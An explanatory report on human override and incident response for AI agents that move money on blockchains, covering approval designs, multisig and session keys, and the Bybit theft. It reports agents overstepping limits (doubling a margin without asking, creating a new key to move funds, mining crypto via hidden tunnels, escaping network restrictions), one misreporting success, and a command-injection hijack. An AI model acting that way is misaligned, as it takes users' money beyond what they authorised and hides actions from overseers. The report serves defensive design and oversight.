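# Incident response and human override for AI agents that make blockchain transactions

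## How an AI agent moves money on a blockchain, and where it can be stopped

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions shared by many computers, with no bank or other central operator that could refuse or delete an entry. Ethereum and Solana, two of the largest, also run smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Over the last few years, developers have begun to give accounts on these networks to AI agents, software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. With an account, an agent can pay for services, trade tokens, lend and borrow. Human override is any power a person has to block, stop, change or undo what such an agent does. Incident response is the organised work that begins when an agent has caused a loss or is about to.

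Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that ordinary money passes through institutions, such as banks, that can halt a payment, freeze an account or often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient, and that blockchains were designed to work without them. Once the network's computers have accepted a transaction, nobody can erase it. Exchanges that swap crypto for ordinary money, firms that keep customers' keys for them, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar) still have some control. Some of these issuers can freeze their token at a given address. The developers of many lending protocols also build in a way to pause or replace the contract code, so Marino and Juels's description of deployed code as generally unalterable is too strong for those protocols. For a simple payment,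 though, nearly all the chances to stop it come before the network records it.

### One payment, from instruction to finality

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay suppliers' invoices, and an invoice for 500 USDC arrives. USDC is a dollar stablecoin.

The agent first makes a plan. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture in which a language model turns the request into steps and a separate validator checks the plan before any tool runs. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building such agents, scores the risk of each proposed operation and blocks those that fall below a trust threshold, which the developer can adjust. At this stage nothing has left the company's own computers, so whoever runs them can stop the payment by stopping the program, and the only deadline is the invoice's due date. However, they may not be watching. *SoK* distinguishes agents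 that only answer questions, agents that carry out an explicit command (such as swapping one ETH for USDC), and agents that receive a goal, such as a higher return, and work toward it over many steps. An employee who set a goal days earlier, unlike one who typed an explicit command, doesn't know which transaction to expect.

Next the agent builds the transaction, which specifies the recipient's address, the amount, the contract function to call, and the fee. Contracts record amounts as whole numbers of a tiny unit (a millionth of a dollar for USDC), so a conversion error of a factor of a thousand can turn $500 into $500,000, and the transaction is still valid. If the payment runs through another contract, such as an exchange, the agent usually has to grant a token approval first, which is a standing permission for another address or contract to move tokens out of the account. The approval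 can remain in force after the payment, and switching the agent off does not cancel it.

A careful operator then simulates the transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain to see its effects before sending it. Simulation would show $500,000 leaving the account to pay a $500 invoice, but not that the address belongs to a fraudster, because a payment to a fraudster executes like any other. Other people's transactions may also change prices or balances after the simulation, so the real transaction can have different effects.

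The next step is signing, where the operator loses most of its control. A private key is a secret number used to produce the signature a blockchain account requires, and whoever has the key controls the account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the key a bearer asset, like cash, and contrasts it with the access key to an ordinary web service, which carries limited permissions. Refusing to sign stops the payment, but once the transaction is signed, anyone who has a copy can send it to the network.

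Who can refuse a transaction depends on the account. If an agent holds the only key to a plain account, nobody else can refuse. A multi-signature account requires signatures from a set number of key holders, for example two out of three, so a person can hold one of the keys that the agent needs. A smart account is run by a program that can enforce rules on what its keys may do. It can cap spending, for example, or give the agent a limited session key that expires. ERC-4337 is the main Ethereum standard for smart accounts. Algithami's survey of 317 works on agents and blockchains arranges existing systems roughly by how much of this stage they hand over to the agent. Some agents only read the ledger, some prepare and simulate a transaction, some act under delegated powers, and some sign on their own.

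A person who has to sign a transaction on Ethereum can take an hour, at the risk that prices move in the meantime. Solana allows much less time, because each transaction normally cites a recent block and the network rejects it once that block is about 150 blocks old. Diachuk (2026), in *Solana Alpenglow is live*, a technical post for the infrastructure vendor RPC Fast, puts this window at roughly 30 seconds, down from about 60 before Solana shortened its block times in October 2026. If the approver takes longer, the agent has to build the transaction again, unless the developer has used a durable nonce, a special account feature that avoids the expiry.

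The agent then broadcasts the transaction. On Ethereum, an ordinary transaction waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a validator (one of the computers that take turns adding blocks) includes it. During the wait, the key holder can try to cancel it by sending a second transaction with the same sequence number and a higher fee, since the network will accept only one of the two. The next block is at most 12 seconds away, so a monitoring program has a fair chance of cancelling in time, but a person has almost none. Anyone can read the mempool, and Algithami describes how traders place their own orders just before and just after a pending one to profit from the price movement it will cause, and advises treating the mempool as hostile. Solana has no such public queue. Its nodes forward a transaction straight to the validators whose turn is next, so in practice the key holder has no chance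 to cancel.

The money moves when the transaction is included in a block, and the record becomes permanent when that block is final. The explainer *Single slot finality* defines an Ethereum block as final when nobody could alter or remove it without burning at least a third of all the ETH that validators have staked as security. The time both steps take differs greatly between networks.

| Network | Interval between blocks | Time to finality |
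|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 12 seconds | about 16 minutes |
| Base, a faster layer on top of Ethereum | 2 seconds at its 2023 launch | about 16 minutes after its data reaches Ethereum |
| Solana | 200 milliseconds | about 150 milliseconds (target) |

The research note *All You Need to Know About One-Round Finality* derives the Ethereum figure from the voting schedule. Two epochs of 32 slots, at 12 seconds per slot, take 12.8 minutes, and a transaction waits on average half an epoch, another 3.2 minutes, before the count starts. The figure is unlikely to fall soon. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that the research group EthLabs has shelved even its modest proposal to cut the slot from 12 seconds to 10. Base and similar layers execute transactions on their own machines and post the results to Ethereum. A user there sees a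 confirmation within seconds, but the transaction is not as final as one on Ethereum until Ethereum has finalised the data.

According to the Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026), Solana replaced its consensus protocol on 21 October 2026 and brought finality down from 12.8 seconds to a target of about 150 milliseconds. Diachuk points out that shorter blocks had already cut the old figure to about 6.4 seconds by then, and that 150 milliseconds covers only the validators' agreement, so a user who sends a transaction will wait longer for a response.

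No operator can call a payment back between inclusion and finality, but the recipient may have to wait for finality before using the money. A bridge, which is a service that moves value from one blockchain to another, cannot safely pass on an Ethereum transaction during those 16 minutes, and a cautious exchange will wait before it credits a deposit. If an agent has just paid a thief, the victim can use that time to alert the bridge or the exchange. Some services do not wait that long. On Solana the delay has now almost disappeared, so an exchange that wants time to react must impose its own hold.

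Protocols can include a timelock, which is a compulsory delay between the decision to make a change and its execution. The delay is often a day or more, during which people can inspect the change and someone with the right to cancel it can do so. Lending protocols put timelocks on changes to their rules, but hardly anyone would want one on a routine payment such as a supplier's invoice.

### Loans, prices and liquidation

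A bad payment mostly costs the sender money, but in lending, an automated system's error can also cost people who have never heard of the system.

A lending protocol is a set of smart contracts that lends tokens against collateral. Take a borrower who deposits one token worth $150 and borrows $100. The protocol counts only part of the collateral toward the loan, here 80%, and this percentage is the liquidation threshold. The loan's safety margin is its health factor:

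health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt = 150 × 0.80 ÷ 100 = 1.2

If the health factor falls below 1, the protocol lets anyone liquidate the loan, which means forcing the sale of the borrower's collateral because it no longer covers the debt by the required margin. This borrower's health factor is exactly 1 when the token is worth $125, since 125 × 0.80 = 100, so a price fall of more than a sixth (16.7%) allows liquidation. A loan with health factor h can withstand a fall of up to 1 − 1/h, ignoring the interest that builds up on the debt.

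The contract cannot look up the token's value itself, so it depends on an oracle, a mechanism that supplies smart contracts with prices and other outside data.

Suppose the oracle's price drops to $124, which lowers the health factor to 0.992. If the protocol lets a liquidator repay half the debt and take collateral worth 5% more than the repayment, the liquidator pays $50, receives $52.50 worth of the token, and keeps $2.50 before fees. Only the liquidator whose transaction lands first gets the bonus. Since every loan is public, competitors can work out in advance the price at which each one becomes open to liquidation, and they run programs that send a liquidation as soon as the oracle's update appears. On Ethereum the liquidation lands in the same block or the next one, within seconds, which leaves no time for human review.

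Suppose the $124 price was an error and the token was worth $150 all along. The liquidator has paid $50 for about 0.42 of a token, which is really worth $63.50, and the borrower has lost $13.50 despite doing nothing wrong. A change of settings can have a similar effect even if the price doesn't move. With the token at $150, lowering the threshold from 80% to 66% gives a health factor of 0.99, which opens the loan to liquidation.

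### Three kinds of system

People use "AI loss" for incidents that involve quite different machinery, and the remedy depends on which machinery it was.

The invoice example describes a language-model agent with a wallet. The text such an agent reads can change what it does. Algithami stresses that its output can vary even on identical input, so passing a test is weak evidence that the next transaction will be safe. The wallet's owner usually bears any loss. The override that matters is revoking the agent's power to sign and any token approvals it has granted.

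A risk agent is an automated system allowed to change a lending protocol's settings, such as the liquidation threshold or the limit on how much users may borrow. It need not contain a language model. Many risk agents follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same data, even when that output is wrong. Those who govern the protocol can revoke the agent's permission, but its last change stays in force until someone reverses it, and reversing it does not undo liquidations that happened in the meantime.

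Losses can also come from code that an AI helped to write. For example, a developer might ask a model for part of a smart contract, a team deploys it, and months later somebody exploits a flaw in it. No agent is acting when the money is taken, so switching off the model would not help. Responders would instead need to pause the contract or replace the faulty code. Blame is also harder to assign, because people chose to deploy the code and either reviewed it or should have done so.

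### Mistake, manipulation, uninstructed action

The cause of a loss is a separate question from the kind of system involved. Marino and Juels open their paper with three episodes that happen to illustrate three causes, but their accounts are secondhand and the details may not be fully accurate.

Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous agent, tried to tip someone about $100 in SOL, Solana's currency, but mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000. No attacker was involved, and the goal was harmless. The paper also reports that the transfer pushed up the price of SOL by 32%, which is hard to believe for a coin that size. A cap on payment size would have stopped the transfer, and so would almost anyone who looked at the amount.

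An attacker manipulated AIxbt, a popular agent that held ETH, into sending them about $100,000 worth. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, in which an outsider gets their own instructions into the system. Asking the agent to double-check itself is a poor defence because the attacker may control the check too, so limits have to be set where the agent cannot change them. An outsider who can move the price an oracle reports can also manipulate a rule-based system.

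In the third episode, Alibaba researchers developing agents found that one had opened hidden network tunnels and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Marino and Juels argue that such behaviour could arise because money helps with almost any goal, so a system in training may learn to acquire it as a shortcut. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it on blockchains. The Alibaba agent, as they describe it, misused computing power and did not spend from a wallet. Their more alarming case, in which an agent told to grow its holdings launches a pyramid scheme, is hypothetical.

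A responder may not have time to tell the causes apart. In the first minute, a decimal error and a hijacked agent can both appear from outside as a large transfer to an unfamiliar address.

### Four views on override

Engineers, protocol communities and their critics disagree about who or what should be able to stop an agent's transactions. Some want a person to approve each transaction, or at least each consequential one, before it executes. Others would let the agent act alone within limits enforced by code, which would hold even if the agent were misled. A third group prefers emergency stops that trigger automatically when losses or prices pass a set limit, arguing that people react too slowly. Still others oppose any override powers, because anyone who can stop a rogue agent can also stop or rob an honest user.

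## Requiring a person to approve transactions first

Approval before execution, also called human in the loop, means that a transaction cannot go ahead until a person agrees to it. Some of its firmest supporters make wallets. One is Ledger, a French company that sells devices for storing private keys. In its *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), Ledger executive Ian Rogers compares an agent's wallet to a credit card in the early years of online shopping, when anyone who had the card number could spend the money. Card companies responded by asking cardholders to confirm the specific purchase as they paid, and Rogers wants people to confirm agents' transactions in the same way.

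Rogers argues that agents built on language models are useful because they find routes to a goal that nobody wrote down in advance, and that for the same reason nobody can guarantee what they will do, even with more rules in the prompt. He therefore proposes a division of roles: "Agents propose. Humans sign. Hardware enforces." The agent can search, plan and draft as it likes, but something outside the model, with fixed rules, determines whether a draft becomes a transaction.

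At a conference of financiers and regulators in Zurich, someone asked Rogers whether a secure screen could show how the model had reached its answer. He thinks this is the wrong thing to want, since a model's account of its own reasoning is often unfaithful. For accountability, he would rather have a record of what the screen displayed, who signed, and when.

A person can also notice problems that no rule covers, such as an invoice from a supplier the company dropped last year. This matters more than it does with a card, because nobody can reverse a blockchain payment.

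Ledger sells the hardware that its argument recommends, but Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, partly agrees. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that replaces most human approvals in Anthropic's coding agent, and warns that the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. By contrast, when the exchange Coinbase launched wallets for agents in February 2026, it complained that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

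### Who holds the keys

In the simplest design, the agent has no key. It builds the transaction and a person signs it on a separate device. Ledger released an open-source toolkit for this in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) reports that the toolkit lets an agent read balances and draft transactions but not move funds. A hijacked agent can still request any number of signatures, as Ledger acknowledges, but it can't sign transactions itself.

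The agent can also be one signer of a multi-signature account. Safe, which makes a widely used account of this type, recommends in its guide *Human approval for AI agent actions* that the agent hold one key and that transactions require two of three signatures, three of five, or five of seven. In the two-of-three version, the agent and one person can pay an invoice together, and two people can still move the money if the agent breaks down or its key is lost. Safe elsewhere rates this arrangement as the most secure but not the fastest, and it warns that collecting signatures can take minutes or hours.

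Security depends on the minimum number of human signatures a transaction needs. In a two-of-three account where an agent holds one key, that minimum is one, so an attacker who controls the agent has to deceive only one person. If the company later gives a second agent the third key to speed things up, the two agents can spend without human approval.

Many companies would ask for approval only above a set amount or for a new recipient. Ledger's product for institutions keeps such a policy in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that holds keys. The policy might require one signature for a small payment and three out of five, including the finance chief's, for a large one. It might also depend on the recipient, the asset or the time of day. The module automatically signs transactions within the policy and stops all others until the right people approve them on their devices.

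The threshold has to apply to totals as well as single payments. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval above $1,000 could send ten payments of $900 without approval. As with any other limit, the agent must not be able to change it.

Another design puts transactions in a delayed queue and lets a person veto them. Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Wiki* describes one for Safe accounts, the Delay Modifier. An authorised address, which could be the agent's, proposes a transaction. The account's owners can dismiss it during a waiting period, after which anyone can execute it. Strictly speaking, this is supervision (human on the loop), because the agent's proposal can go ahead unless an owner dismisses it. The queue runs in order, and owners cancel a transaction by moving a counter forward, so cancelling the third transaction also discards the first two if they are still waiting.

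### When nobody is watching

An approval step and a veto queue give similar protection while a reviewer is at her desk. When she is asleep, only the approval step blocks a payment, because a veto queue lets it through unless someone objects.

For a supplier's invoice, blocking is nearly always the better default. If nobody responds over the weekend, the supplier waits until Monday and an attacker who has hijacked the agent gains nothing. A veto queue gives that attacker a reason to strike on Friday evening. If someone checks the queue at 18:00 on Friday and not again until 9:00 on Monday, the waiting period must be longer than 63 hours to protect the account over the weekend. The queue's code can also fail. Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) warned in June that one version of the Delay Modifier contained a flaw, and advised most users of that version to remove it.

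Blocking can also cause a loss. Suppose an agent wants to add collateral to a loan whose health factor is close to 1. If nobody approves in time, a liquidator takes part of the collateral at a discount. It therefore makes sense for the default to depend on the type of transaction. Transfers to an outside address should wait for a person, while repayments of the owner's debt, up to some limit, might go ahead without one. AWS advises setting a timeout on each approval request, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For a loan near liquidation, someone has to decide beforehand which default is safe.

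Signers may also disappear permanently. *Safer Safes*, from Optimism, which develops a network on top of Ethereum, describes a remedy. The owners name a fallback owner in advance, who can challenge the signers to prove they are still there. If they don't cancel the challenge before the deadline, the fallback owner takes control. This keeps the account usable, but signers who miss the challenge lose control of the whole account, so they need a long deadline and an alert they will see.

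The same software includes a timelock for transactions that the owners sign. Optimism built an earlier version around a very visible queue, because people can't cancel a transaction if they don't know it is waiting. According to the specification, the timelock does not cover transactions sent through modules, which are add-ons that can move money without the usual signatures. Developers often connect agents through modules, and a company that does so could monitor the queue without ever seeing its agent's transactions.

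### What waiting costs

For trades, it is possible to put a number on Coinbase's complaint. Prices move while the approver is reading, and the standard estimate of how far is:

typical move = annual volatility × √(waiting time in years)

Volatility is the standard deviation of price changes over a year. Suppose a token's volatility is 70%, a round number chosen for illustration. Ten minutes is about 0.000019 years, and the square root of that is 0.0044. Multiplying this by 70% gives a standard deviation of about 0.3% over ten minutes, or $300 on a $100,000 trade.

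| Wait | Typical move at 70% volatility | On $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.07% | $70 |
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | $300 |
| 1 hour | 0.75% | $750 |
| 1 day | 3.7% | $3,700 |
| 63 hours (the weekend above) | 5.9% | $5,900 |

Because of the square root, a wait four times as long only doubles the move.

The $300 could be a gain or a loss, since the price is about as likely to move in the trader's favour as against. A company that is simply converting part of its treasury therefore takes on some risk by waiting ten minutes, but loses close to nothing on average. An agent that exploits a price gap between two exchanges loses the entire profit, because the gap will have closed. A borrower near liquidation may have to pay the liquidation penalty. Delaying a stablecoin payment costs almost nothing unless the invoice is overdue. Volatility also jumps in a crash, when an agent is most likely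 to need a quick answer. At 200% volatility, the ten-minute figure is about 0.9%.

A company can weigh this cost against the benefit of a review. Review is worth it when

p × L × c > R + D

where p is the chance that the transaction is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the share of wrong transactions that the reviewer catches, R the cost of the reviewer's time and D the cost of the delay.

If delaying the $100,000 trade costs the full $300 and the reviewer's time costs $10, review costs $310. If a mistake would lose the whole amount and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, review saves more than it costs when more than about one trade in 290 is wrong ($310 ÷ $90,000 is 0.34%). For a stablecoin payment of the same size, the delay cost D is roughly zero, so the threshold falls to about one payment in 9,000, and it would be hard to justify leaving a person out of the decision.

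L is easy to underestimate for small payments, because it is the most that the transaction could take from the account, which may be far more than the agent means to pay. If an agent makes the thousandfold conversion error on one $500 invoice in 10,000, the expected loss is $50 per invoice. A reviewer who costs $10 per invoice and catches 90% of such errors is then worth having, although a spending cap would stop that error more cheaply. For an unlimited token approval, L is the account's whole balance of that token, including any it receives later.

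The formula leaves out the good transactions that a reviewer refuses. It also treats c as fixed, but each extra request may lower c for all the others.

### How often people catch a bad request

The main objection to requiring approval is that people click "approve" without looking. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. The best recent evidence comes from programming, where agents constantly ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's language-model agent for writing and running software, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and called the problem approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August.

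A high approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. Perhaps they do, but a plan is also easier to disagree with as a matter of taste.

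The company's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

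If reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong trades, the $100,000 trade is worth reviewing only if more than one trade in 44 is wrong. If they catch 5%, the threshold rises to one in 16. No sensible company would let an agent trade if it made mistakes that often.

These numbers call for caution because Anthropic designed the test and wanted to replace the human reviewers with the automatic one it was comparing them to. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, which probably made them careless, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. If those who got through 50 requests were the fastest clickers from the start, fatigue explains only part of the decline. A treasurer who approves three large payments a day, with her own job at stake, should do much better than 13.6%, but how much better is unknown, and a company that relies on her ought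 to test this.

The automatic reviewer, which is itself a language model, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it allowed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone. A tired person who reviews commands after an automatic check is likely to add little protection.

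Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the automatic reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the sessions.

People who tire of approval requests also turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that allow practically any command. Wallet users can do the same by raising the approval threshold until it never applies, or by granting an unlimited token approval so that the agent stops sending requests.

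Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, concluded from the 93% figure that human approval no longer works as a meaningful control. The experiment supports that conclusion for a stream of routine requests, but not for rare, high-value decisions. Since the experiment, Anthropic has continued to recommend that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Bybit, February 2025

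On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion worth of ETH from the exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The FBI has attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government. No AI agent proposed or signed anything, but Bybit had the protection that supporters of human approval recommend. Several people each held a hardware device, and three of them had to sign.

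Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how it failed. Bybit kept the money in a Safe account. The attackers had broken into the computer of a Safe developer and altered the web page on which customers propose and sign transactions. For everyone else the page worked normally. When a Bybit signer went to approve what looked like a routine transfer from the exchange's offline reserve to its online wallet, the altered page:

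1. saved a copy of the real transaction;
2. sent a different one to the signer's device;
3. collected the signature;
4. put the real transaction back, so that the next signer would also see a routine transfer.

The substitute transaction used a delegatecall, an instruction that runs another contract's code with full power over the account's stored data. The attackers had named their function "transfer", like an ordinary token payment, but instead of moving money it overwrote the record of which program the account runs. Once they had the three signatures, they sent the transaction to the network themselves. The account then ran their program, which they used to empty the account.

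Bybit's chief executive signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers had seen the correct address on the page and that he had not checked the data on his Ledger device before signing.

It isn't clear that looking at the request more carefully would have helped the signers. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the two signing requests side by side. They differed visibly in the destination address and in a field marked "operation", which held a 1 where a plain transfer has a 0. The rest was a string of code that no person can read. Bybit had also signed a legitimate delegatecall in January, so even a signer who understood the field might have let it pass. Some hardware wallets of the time could not display structured requests, so their owners had to sign blind.

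Requiring three signatures added little, because all the signers relied on the same page. If three reviewers each catch 13.6% of bad requests independently, together they will catch about 35%, but if they are all misled by one fault, the second and third signatures add nothing. Larger groups can fail in the same way. For example, voters at the lending protocol Moonwell passed a faulty change to its settings.

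### What an approval has to fix

At Bybit, the signers thought they were approving a transfer, but their signatures authorised something else. An approval is useful only if it applies to one exact action and the system refuses any other action.

The recipient and the amount are the obvious details for an approval to fix. Cobo's *Silent Override* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which neither was fixed. A user told a language-model agent to open a leveraged Bitcoin position on Drift, a trading platform on Solana, with 0.1 SOL as margin. That was worth $8.32, which was 20 cents less than Drift required. The agent doubled the margin to 0.2 SOL without asking and reported success. The user found out several minutes later from the wallet's balance. In another incident that Cobo describes, an agent wrongly concluded that the user's wallet could not sign a purchase on Polymarket, a prediction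 market, so it created a new key, moved the money to that key's address and made the purchase from there.

Cobo sells custody services and nobody has independently confirmed either story, but Cobo's remedy is sound. Software outside the agent compares each field of the finished transaction with the approved one. If the trade can't go through at 0.1 SOL, the agent has to stop and ask for approval again.

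An approval should also apply only to a specific contract, function, set of arguments and type of call. A rule that allowed plain transfers and refused delegatecalls would have protected Bybit.

An approval also needs an expiry. On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift after inducing two of the five members of its Security Council to sign malicious transactions in advance (BlockSec, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* notes that two signatures were enough to hand over administrative control of the platform. No AI agent was involved. An ordinary Solana transaction would have expired within a minute or two, but these used durable nonces, a feature that lets slow approvers avoid the expiry. The signatures therefore stayed valid until the attackers were ready. A company that uses durable nonces to give its reviewers more time should add its own deadline.

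Finally, the approver should see the balance changes that a simulation predicts, with a tolerance, such as "at most 100,000 USDC leaves and at least 39 ETH arrives". If prices move beyond that tolerance during the wait, the transaction fails and the agent has to ask again. The display also has to list changes to permissions, signers, and the code that the account runs, because a dangerous transaction may not change any balances right away. A simulation of the Bybit transaction would have shown no money leaving the account, and so would a simulation of an unlimited token approval.

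It is less clear whether an approval request should include the agent's reasons. AWS recommends including them, along with the action, its likely impact and what the agent has done so far, so that the reviewer can decide quickly. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from its automatic reviewer, because a persuasive agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision. People can be persuaded too, so for a payment it seems safer to show the invoice itself and leave out the agent's argument for paying it.

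All of this has to appear on a device that the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, whoever hijacks the agent can also change what the approver reads. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on human approval of agents' actions, formally defines two requirements for an approval system. It should accept an honest person's approval (completeness), and no attacker should be able to make it accept an approval that the person did not give (approval-binding). The paper proves that no system can meet both requirements if it consists only of the person, the platform and the service that carries out the action. Intuitively, a platform that carries every message between the person and the service can show the person one thing and send the service another. The remedy is to add a trusted device outside the agent's control.

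Ledger and *I-HITL* disagree about whether phones are secure enough for approving transactions. Rogers says that a phone or laptop, with its browser, messaging apps and possible malware, can't securely sign an important transaction. *I-HITL* finds that ordinary hardware wallets are not sufficient for its purposes either, and its prototype, Countersign, runs on phones, using their built-in protected key storage and their ability to prove that the app is genuine. Hardware wallets fell short at Bybit because, although they kept the signers' keys safe, they did not show the signers in readable form what they were signing. Rivas and colleagues suggest replacing the general-purpose account with a contract that can make only the few transfers the exchange needs, so that even a small screen could describe them in plain words.

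Under Safe's guide for agents, human signers check and approve the agent's proposals in Safe's web interface or mobile app. The Bybit attackers had altered that web interface. According to Rivas and colleagues, Safe's server has since begun to reject proposals whose signatures don't match their contents, which blocks one route of attack. This doesn't protect a signer whose web page shows false information, so for a large sum the signer still has to read the transaction on the signing device.

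### Raising the catch rate

Supporters of requiring approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and argue that it describes review done badly. A company that keeps an approval step can improve it in several ways.

The easiest fix is to ask for approval less often. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and 190 of them are small amounts to known suppliers, code can handle those 190 and a person can review the other ten carefully. AWS likewise recommends an automatic first pass, so that only ambiguous cases reach a reviewer. A company could also ask the reviewer to approve a plan, such as up to $20,000 this week to six named suppliers, and have the account enforce those limits. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some reason to think people read them, but a plan with forty suppliers would probably get as little attention as forty separate requests.

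Another improvement is to decode and simulate the transaction on a separate system. Rivas and colleagues think that an internal service that compared Bybit's transactions with a fixed policy might have prevented the theft. Such a service would have to take its data from what the signing device received, because data from the altered page would have shown the same routine transfer. It would also have to be able to block the transaction. The Safe account accepted the transaction from anyone who had the three signatures, so if the service had only sent a warning after the last signature, the thieves might have submitted the transaction before anyone could respond. If the service holds a required key of its own, no transaction can go through until the service has checked it. Bybit did have an automated risk system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but Communications of the ACM considers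 it unlikely that the system covered the developer's computer or the altered page.

A company can also measure how often its reviewers catch bad transactions by planting some among the real ones, much as Anthropic did. Some should contain a wrong amount or a recipient that is one character off. Others should look right on the web page but wrong on the device, which is the error that cost Bybit its money. The measured rate then replaces the guess for c in the formula. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer stops 18 of 20 planted transactions, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

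Planting transactions is riskier than planting coding commands, which Anthropic could choose not to run after a tester approved them. A signed transaction is dangerous in itself, so planted ones have to be impossible to execute even with every signature, for instance because they cite a sequence number the account has already used.

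## Letting agents act alone within limits set in code

Supporters of limits in code want a person to decide in advance what an agent may do, and software to enforce that decision on every transaction. An account that can pay at most $1,000 a day to six suppliers will block a payment to a seventh even when no reviewer is awake, whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has hijacked it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper on AI agents in general from researchers at Google, Nvidia and three American universities, among others, argues that training models to resist manipulation, as developers have mostly tried to do, can't be enough. Attackers kept beating such defences in image classifiers and now keep beating them in language models with little extra effort. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats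 an ordinary program. The model may request any action, but a separate piece of software, the reference monitor, permits or rejects each request according to an explicit policy. The monitor has to see every request, the agent must be unable to tamper with it, and the policy should grant only the permissions the task needs.

One objection is that a capable agent will find a way around the monitor. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that the restrictions never covered every route, since the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. This argument is hard to refute, because one can describe any escape as an incomplete implementation. But it gives wallet designers a reason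 to look for other routes to the money, such as a second key or an old token approval.

This approach suits payments better than most other agent tasks because code can already read a transaction's amount, recipient and function. The paper's hardest open problem is how to translate instructions like "do not share sensitive data" into rules that a machine can check. Some payment instructions, such as "pay only genuine invoices", still need that translation. Enforcing a policy also doesn't show that it captures what people wanted, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. People can therefore still cause a loss by choosing a bad limit rather than by carelessly approving a transaction.

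### How a smart account checks a session key

The owner keeps the main key to the smart account and registers a second one, the session key, for the agent. When a transaction arrives with the agent's signature, the account's program checks it roughly as follows:

1. The key is on record and has not expired.
2. The transaction calls a permitted contract, and a permitted function of that contract.
3. The recipient is on the allowlist, a list of permitted addresses.
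4. The amount is within the cap per transaction and, added to what the key has already spent in the current period, within the cap for that period.
5. If the transaction is a trade, it brings in at least a minimum amount.

If any check fails, the transaction fails and the money stays where it is. Otherwise the program executes the transaction and adds the amount to its running total.

The second and third checks are easy to confuse. When an agent pays in USDC, its transaction calls a function on the USDC contract, and the supplier's address appears only in that function's arguments. An allowlist that contains just the USDC contract would let the agent pay anyone. The contract also has a function for granting token approvals, so the account has to distinguish between functions too.

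The fifth check limits slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the trade gets. If ETH costs $2,500, an agent that sells 1,000 USDC should receive 0.4 ETH. With a slippage limit of 1%, the account accepts no less than 0.396 ETH. Exchanges usually let the trader set a minimum, but a hijacked agent could set it to zero. The account therefore has to calculate the minimum itself from an oracle's price, which makes the check only as reliable as the oracle.

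An expiry date ends the agent's access even if nobody notices a problem. Developers choose very different periods. Polygon's *Setup and wallets* describes agent wallets whose sessions last six months. In the expiry-check code published by Klink, a small wallet developer, an expiry of zero means the session never ends.

To revoke a key early, the owner sends a transaction that removes it from the account's records. The agent can keep spending until the network includes that transaction, which takes several seconds on Ethereum. Any token approvals the agent has already granted remain in force after the key is revoked.

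### Ethereum's standards and a sample permission

ERC-4337, the main standard for smart accounts, lets developers decide which rules an account applies to its keys. A newer standard, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account adopt a smart contract's code and gain features such as session keys without moving to a new address. It has been live on Ethereum since 7 May 2025, according to Eco's *EIP-7702 Explained*. However, the account's original private key keeps full control, so an agent that holds that key can bypass the limits.

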